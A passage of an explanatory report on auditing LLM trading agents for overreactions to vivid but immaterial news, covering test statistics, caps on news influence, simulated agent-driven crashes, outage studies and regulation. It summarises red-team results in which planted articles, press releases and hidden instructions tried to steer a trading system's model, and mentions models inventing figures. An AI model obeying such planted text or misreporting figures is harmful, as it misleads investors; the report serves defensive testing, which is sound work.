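| Dull, immaterial | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Vivid, immaterial | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Dull, material | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Vivid, material | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| False-positive rate | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Material items traded | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

All three trained agents have a false-positive rate of zero, but two of them now miss the dull material item. Halving every move doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same. Subtracting two points from every move makes the ranking worse, because the agent can no longer distinguish the loan notice from the stationery notice. Only the last agent has learned to tell material news from immaterial news.

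The test should also include pairs of company statements that differ by a few words, some with a change that matters and some with a harmless rewording. A more discriminating agent would still respond when the wording changes to "up to 20%" but not when it changes to "about 20%". Several pairs from each of many kinds of event would be more informative than hundreds from one kind, because an agent's mistakes on similar stories are likely to be related.

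Finally, the developer needs a control for the training, because random steering worked almost as well as targeted steering in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The developer can fine-tune a second copy of the agent on the same stories with the material and immaterial labels shuffled. If that copy also becomes less sensitive to the lightning strike, the improvement did not come from learning which news matters.

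## Auditing an agent before it trades

A system built around a trained model can still overreact, because the feed, the filter, the summaries and the software that sizes trades all affect the final order. An audit tests the whole system before the agent handles real money. The audit record should be complete enough for someone else to repeat the audit.

### Preparing the test

The auditor first writes down the agent's mandate and time horizon, which determine what counts as a mistake. The mandate should also state whether the agent looks for new stocks to buy or manages a fixed list.

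Next, the auditor freezes the model, prompt, tools and feed. This requires a dated version of the model, because a provider can change the model behind a general name. Web search is harder to freeze. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested four AI services for the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator, and saw one service consult dozens of sources for one query and only two for a comparable one. To avoid this variation, the auditor can have the agent search a saved collection of articles, and then run a smaller batch of tests with live search.

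The test stories should include dull and vivid versions of both material and immaterial events. Some should describe real events from after the model's release, and others should describe invented events, so that the model cannot remember what happened next. Wang and Saxena show how much memory can distort a result. When Gemini 3.5 Flash read a famous hoax from 2013 in its original form, it sold in 28% of decisions, and in most of its other answers it identified the hoax. After they replaced one well-known name with a job title, it sold in 96%. An auditor who used only the original would have passed an agent that fails on hoaxes it doesn't recognize.

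The bank should also include vivid news about the wrong company. In the CNMV tests, a model used Amadeus Fire's accounts instead of Amadeus IT Group's. An agent that makes this kind of mistake could sell the pump maker's shares after a fire at a company with a similar name.

The auditor must set the pass marks before seeing any results. *Track or Follow?* offers a useful example. Its researchers wrote down their questions, prompts, model versions, analysis code and the sentences they would use to report each result. They then recorded a digital fingerprint of this plan, and the software blocked every calculation that used the outcomes until they had recorded it. Two of their three main predictions failed, and the paper reports both failures.

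### How many stories are enough

For each story, the auditor runs the paired test with a dull control and repeats it, because the agent's answers vary. Suppose the agent's position has a standard deviation of one percentage point across identical runs. The auditor counts a false reaction if the average positions after the vivid and dull versions differ by more than one point. With 30 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is √(2/30), or 0.26 points. An agent that treats both versions alike would exceed the one-point limit by chance on about one story in 9,000. An agent whose true average difference is 1.5 points would exceed it 97% of the time.

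The number of stories determines how low a false-reaction rate the audit can support. If an agent reacts falsely to 1% of stories, its chance of getting through 300 independent stories without a single false reaction is:

> 0.99^300 = 0.049, or 4.9%

If the auditor tests the agent on 300 vivid but irrelevant stories and sees no overreactions, the overreaction rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, when no overreactions are seen, the upper limit is three divided by the number of stories.

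Requiring a perfect score will often fail a good agent. The auditor can allow a few false reactions by testing more stories. Each row of this table supports the same conclusion, a rate below 1% with 95% confidence:

| False reactions allowed | Independent stories needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
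| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

Whether a 1% false-reaction rate is low enough depends on how many immaterial stories the agent reads. At 980 a day, it would react falsely to about ten. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, or about one false reaction a day, requires testing the agent on roughly 3,000 immaterial stories without a false reaction. The result applies only to the kinds of stories in the test bank, so testing on accident stories gives little evidence of how the agent will react to celebrity gossip.

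An agent could react slightly in the same direction to every story and still stay below the one-point limit each time. To catch this, the auditor averages the differences over all the stories and sets a second pass mark. For example, the 90% confidence interval for the average might have to lie within 0.1 points of zero.

### Why near-copies do not count

A language model can turn one lightning story into 300 versions in a few minutes by changing the company, sign and street name. If the agent ignores one version, it will probably ignore the rest for the same reason, so passing all 300 would be little more evidence than passing one.

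Statisticians estimate the number of independent tests that a set of similar ones is worth with a formula:

> effective number = total ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of versions of each event, and r is the correlation between the agent's results on two versions of the same event. Suppose the bank has 30 events, each in ten versions. If r is 0.5, the 300 stories count as about 55 independent ones, and a perfect score supports only the claim that the rate is below 5.3%. If r is 1, they count as 30, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

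Running the same prompt 30 times doesn't add independent stories either, because it only measures the reaction to one story more precisely.

### A separate pass mark for missed news

An agent that never reads the news would pass every test so far. *Track or Follow?* shows that a good score of this kind can easily mislead. The researchers planted misleading articles and measured how often the articles got a stock into the portfolio. They succeeded 0.1% of the time when the system judged all of a stock's news with one question, and 10.5% of the time when it judged each item separately.

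The first version had mostly stopped using good news as a reason to buy, which makes it look much safer. The system learns from past returns how much weight to give its news reader, and that weight was zero or negative in 99% of weeks. When the researchers reversed the weight's sign, the planted articles succeeded 21.9% of the time.

The audit therefore needs to require a minimum reaction to material news. If the agent moves in the right direction on all of 29 independent material stories, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it does so on more than about 90% of such stories. If one miss is allowed, the auditor needs 46 stories. These should include dull stories like the loan notice and small changes of wording like "up to 20%", since an agent could react correctly to every explosion and still miss both.

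The auditor should require the same version of the agent, with the same settings, to pass both tests. Averaging the two kinds of error into one score would let an agent make up for missing relevant news by ignoring more irrelevant events.

### Paper trading and later changes

An agent that passes then trades on paper, reading live news and placing simulated orders at live prices. This tests parts of the system that a prepared prompt leaves out, such as duplicate stories in the feed and the agent's own notes from the day before.

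Live news stories aren't labelled as material or irrelevant, so the auditor starts with the agent's trades and tests which stories caused them. The auditor takes the saved prompt behind a sale, removes one news item at a time, and reruns the decision several times for each removal. If the agent stops selling only when a story about lightning is missing, that story caused the sale. The auditor should also examine a random sample of items that led to no trade, because some of them may have been material.

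The profit from a few weeks of paper trading is mostly luck, so it should not decide whether the agent passes.

The auditor has to repeat the audit after every change to the model, the prompt, the feed or the model that writes the summaries. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found that the four services improved substantially between April 2025 and January 2026, making fewer arithmetic errors and inventing fewer figures. An update could just as easily make an agent more sensitive to vivid but irrelevant news. If the rate of false reactions has risen to 5%, a quick check with 59 new, independent stories has a 95% chance of revealing at least one, and any false reaction would call for the full audit. The auditor should keep some stories back for these checks, because a developer who sees the whole bank will end up tuning the agent to it.

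### Limiting how far text can move a position

Even an agent with a 1% false-reaction rate will eventually react to something like the lightning strike. The trading system in *Track or Follow?* limits the damage by not letting its language model make the final decision. The model answers fixed questions about the news, and ordinary code chooses the stocks and sets the positions in a weekly portfolio drawn from 100 large American companies.

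The model first screens each headline and up to six sentences of its summary, labeling whether each one reports a development and whether it expresses an opinion. The code keeps only those that report a development and express no opinion. The model then answers 13 questions about each remaining item, including whether it is new and relevant to the company. If the model labels an item promotional, the code cuts the item's weight to a quarter.

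The code groups similar headlines into one story, whose weight grows slowly as reports are added. By the paper's formula, a group of 30 reports weighs about 1.85 times as much as a single report. That would remove most of the advantage the lightning story gained from repetition.

The screening still relies on the model's judgement, and it removes opinions more reliably than trivial facts. "Lightning struck the company's sign on Tuesday" would probably pass because it is a neutral report of a real event. The report's influence would then stay small only if the model later rated its importance and effect as low.

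The next protection, which does not depend on those answers, limits how much the news can change a stock's score. The system calculates one score for each stock from prices, accounts and economic data, which it treats as trusted, and a second from the news. It limits the news score to twice the standard deviation of the trusted scores. If that standard deviation is 0.1, the news can add or subtract at most 0.2, however many articles appear.

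This cap is loose, because a change of two standard deviations could lift an average company almost to the top of the list. Limits based on rank are stricter. The system selects 20 stocks, and news can bring a stock in only if the trusted data already place it in the top 30. News cannot raise a holding above the size the trusted data justify. It also cannot remove a stock that the trusted data rank in the top ten unless a serious company filing or an unusual price move supports the change.

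If the pump maker ranked eighth, the lightning story alone could not remove it from the portfolio. The story could still halve the holding if the model mistook the lightning strike for a serious problem. If enough other investors sold, the resulting fall in price could count as the supporting evidence.

The limits held in all 8,912 checks in which the researchers set the news scores to their most damaging values, but the agent could still make many mistakes within those limits. Invented facts written as ordinary reports got a stock into the portfolio in 22.5% of attempts, and planted press releases did so in 31.5%. Attempts to get a holding removed or halved succeeded 57% of the time. Stock promotion, which is closer to vivid writing without new facts, succeeded in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 4.8% without the screening questions about instructions and promotion. For three other types,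 including hidden instructions to the model, none of 173 attempts succeeded. The paper gives an upper limit of 2.1% on the success rate for these types, slightly above the 1.7% from the rule of thumb, because it uses a two-sided interval.

A cap also blocks some good decisions. If the pump maker ranked 50th, even a huge new order could not get it into the portfolio that week. In this system the loss was probably small, because the news did not detectably improve the ranking of stocks. A fund that profits from reading news faster than others would lose more from the same cap.

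The system also records why each position changed. The code adds up the contributions to a score, so a decision card can list exactly how much each news item contributed. For example, a card might show that the loan notice lowered the pump maker's score by 0.06 and the lightning strike lowered it by 0.01. When planted articles succeeded, the cards ranked the responsible item first in 88% of cases. The cards are much better evidence of why a position changed than a model's own explanation.

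A cap on the weight given to news is more reliable in code than in a prompt. In the CNMV tests, the more detailed prompt set the weight of news sentiment at 12% of each company's score, but the models sometimes added up the parts incorrectly. In one case, a model reported a score of 0.71 when it should have been 0.56.

### Position limits, loss limits and halts

Limits outside the model matter more when many agents use the same model. Wang and Saxena tested this in a simulated market for one share with a constant value of $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. The agents traded as often as the real models had in the same situation. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100.

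Ten minutes into the simulated hour, the agents received an unconfirmed report of bad news about the company. The price fell at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, in 92% with 200, and in all runs with 300. The price crashed because each agent sold its whole position in a single order and all the orders arrived within four minutes. Mixing three models hardly reduced the crashes, but spreading out the agents' decisions did. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the price crashed in 13% of runs with 400 agents, but still in 97% with 600.

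The report in this experiment would have been material if true, so the result does not show what agents would do after a lightning strike. But it allows a rough estimate of how much a smaller mistake would lower the price. The other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price falls below $100, so steady sales of 200 shares a second should lower it by about $2.50. In the simulation, it falls by $2.60. If 400 agents each sold 3% of their shares over four minutes, they would sell 15 shares a second, lowering the price by only about $0.19. A limit on the size of each trade would therefore prevent most of the damage, even if every agent made the same mistake.

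The researchers tested two other controls outside the model. One freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall. The other limits each agent to 300 shares and stops it trading once it has lost 3%. The table shows the average of the deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents. In the second column, a large sale by someone else starts the crash.

| Control | After the report | After an outside sale |
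|---|---:|---:|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 9.2% |

A loss limit has to stop the agent from trading. When the researchers instead had agents sell their shares at a 3% loss, as an ordinary stop-loss order does, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price enough to push other agents past their own limits, and those agents' sales lowered it further.

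A drawback of freezes is that the agents' ordinary trades can trigger them. In an hour without any shock, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered 0.6 freezes on average, and 400 Gemini agents triggered 2.4. Relying on the exchange instead would not have worked, because the price fell too gradually to trigger the pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks. That pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with the bad report and 200 or 400 agents.

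The simulated market is fairly thin, and it takes more agents to crash a deeper one. Crashing a market five times as deep took 1,500 agents. That is about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and use the same model.

### Evidence from markets when ChatGPT is down

Agents may not be as alike as the simulation assumes. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had six leading models forecast returns from the same headlines and found large, systematic differences between the forecasts. Agents can also make prices more accurate. In the market simulated in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the price stayed closer to the fundamental value as language-model agents replaced traders who acted at random. That result depends on the agents recognising when a price is wrong, which a vivid story could prevent.

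Outages of a popular model provide a natural experiment in real markets. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), Xiaoxue He compared trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times on the five previous days. Small investors traded 5.6% less during outages, and measures based on trading volume suggest that they disagreed more. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to fall slightly further within minutes of heavy selling by small investors, then recover over the next few days, as one would expect if these investors had overreacted together. This pattern disappeared during outages, and it was weaker for companies with a lot of recent news.

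The evidence is suggestive. Most of the differences in the selling pattern were significant only at the 10% level, and heavy buying was not followed by a similar reversal. The study had no data on what people asked ChatGPT, and it concerns people taking its advice rather than agents placing orders. Market-wide price swings were 27.5% smaller during outages, but with only 21 outages, a few unusually calm days could explain much of that difference.

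Another study of outages, *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that prices absorbed information more slowly while ChatGPT was down. The paper's theoretical model reconciles the two results. In it, language models at first make markets more efficient, then less efficient as more investors use them and their errors become correlated.

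Neither study separates relevant news from irrelevant news. *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* comes closer, because it compares how share prices react to particular articles during outages at the providers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and at other times. But it uses only articles with a high relevance score for the company, according to *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026). Repeating the comparison with low-relevance articles would show whether these models make investors react more to news that doesn't matter.

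### What a human supervisor adds

Another safeguard outside the model is a person who approves each trade. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk compared three ways of using the four AI services to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index. The first used a simple question, the second used detailed instructions, and the third added a person who reviewed the answers and had the model correct its mistakes. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they bought the five companies with the highest scores and sold short the five with the lowest.

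The portfolios beat the index by an average of 0.35 percentage points a month with the simple question, 2.24 with the detailed instructions and 3.04 with human review. The gain from human review is less certain than it appears. Over all 35 companies, the share of correct predictions fell from 57.9% to 57.1% with human review. The reviews could also continue after the first trading day of the month, even though returns were counted from that day. The reviewers were supposed to use only earlier information, but they may have noticed how prices were moving.

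The errors Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found are a better reason for supervision. The models used figures from the wrong year, treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, and sometimes flagged their own mistakes but kept using the wrong numbers. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk warn that a fluent explanation can hide a wrong number, and they recommend making the model show its calculations, checking the source of every figure, running a second check on the answer, and keeping a person in charge throughout.

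None of this tests whether a supervisor who has also seen the lightning video would notice an overreaction. If people will approve the agent's trades, the auditor should include those people in the paired tests and measure how often they approve a sale after the vivid story and after the dull one.

### What regulators require

Rules for computer trading already require several of these protections, but none of the rules and guidance described here mentions testing whether an agent can tell relevant from irrelevant news.

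The European Union's main rules on algorithmic trading are a law called MiFID II and a technical standard called RTS 6. Firms must test trading algorithms before using them, check orders before they reach the market, and be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once. The tests must show, among other things, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. RTS 6 does not mention cases such as selling after a lightning strike, though one could argue that this is unintended behaviour for a long-term investor.

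ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how the EU's securities regulator expects national authorities to supervise these firms. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider its influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. The briefing is not binding, and it interprets algorithmic trading broadly. Human involvement does not exempt a firm if a computer sets even one detail of the order other than where to send it, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. An agent that chooses how many pump shares to sell could therefore fall under the rules even if a person approves the sale.

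In the United States, the market-access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, but a small, pointless sale of pump shares would pass. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, applies its existing rules whatever technology a firm uses, so the firm stays responsible for what its AI does, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI* guidance suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to data, where to involve a person, how to track decisions and how to restrict what the agent can do. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported that no formal rule changes had followed.

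The United Kingdom inherited RTS 6 when it left the EU, though the two versions may since have diverged. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, but a warning is not guidance on what to test. They also cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked either a way to shut down their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures.

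These rules apply to firms. A customer who connects a home-made agent to a brokerage account is subject to the broker's order limits, but usually has nobody to check how the agent interprets the news.
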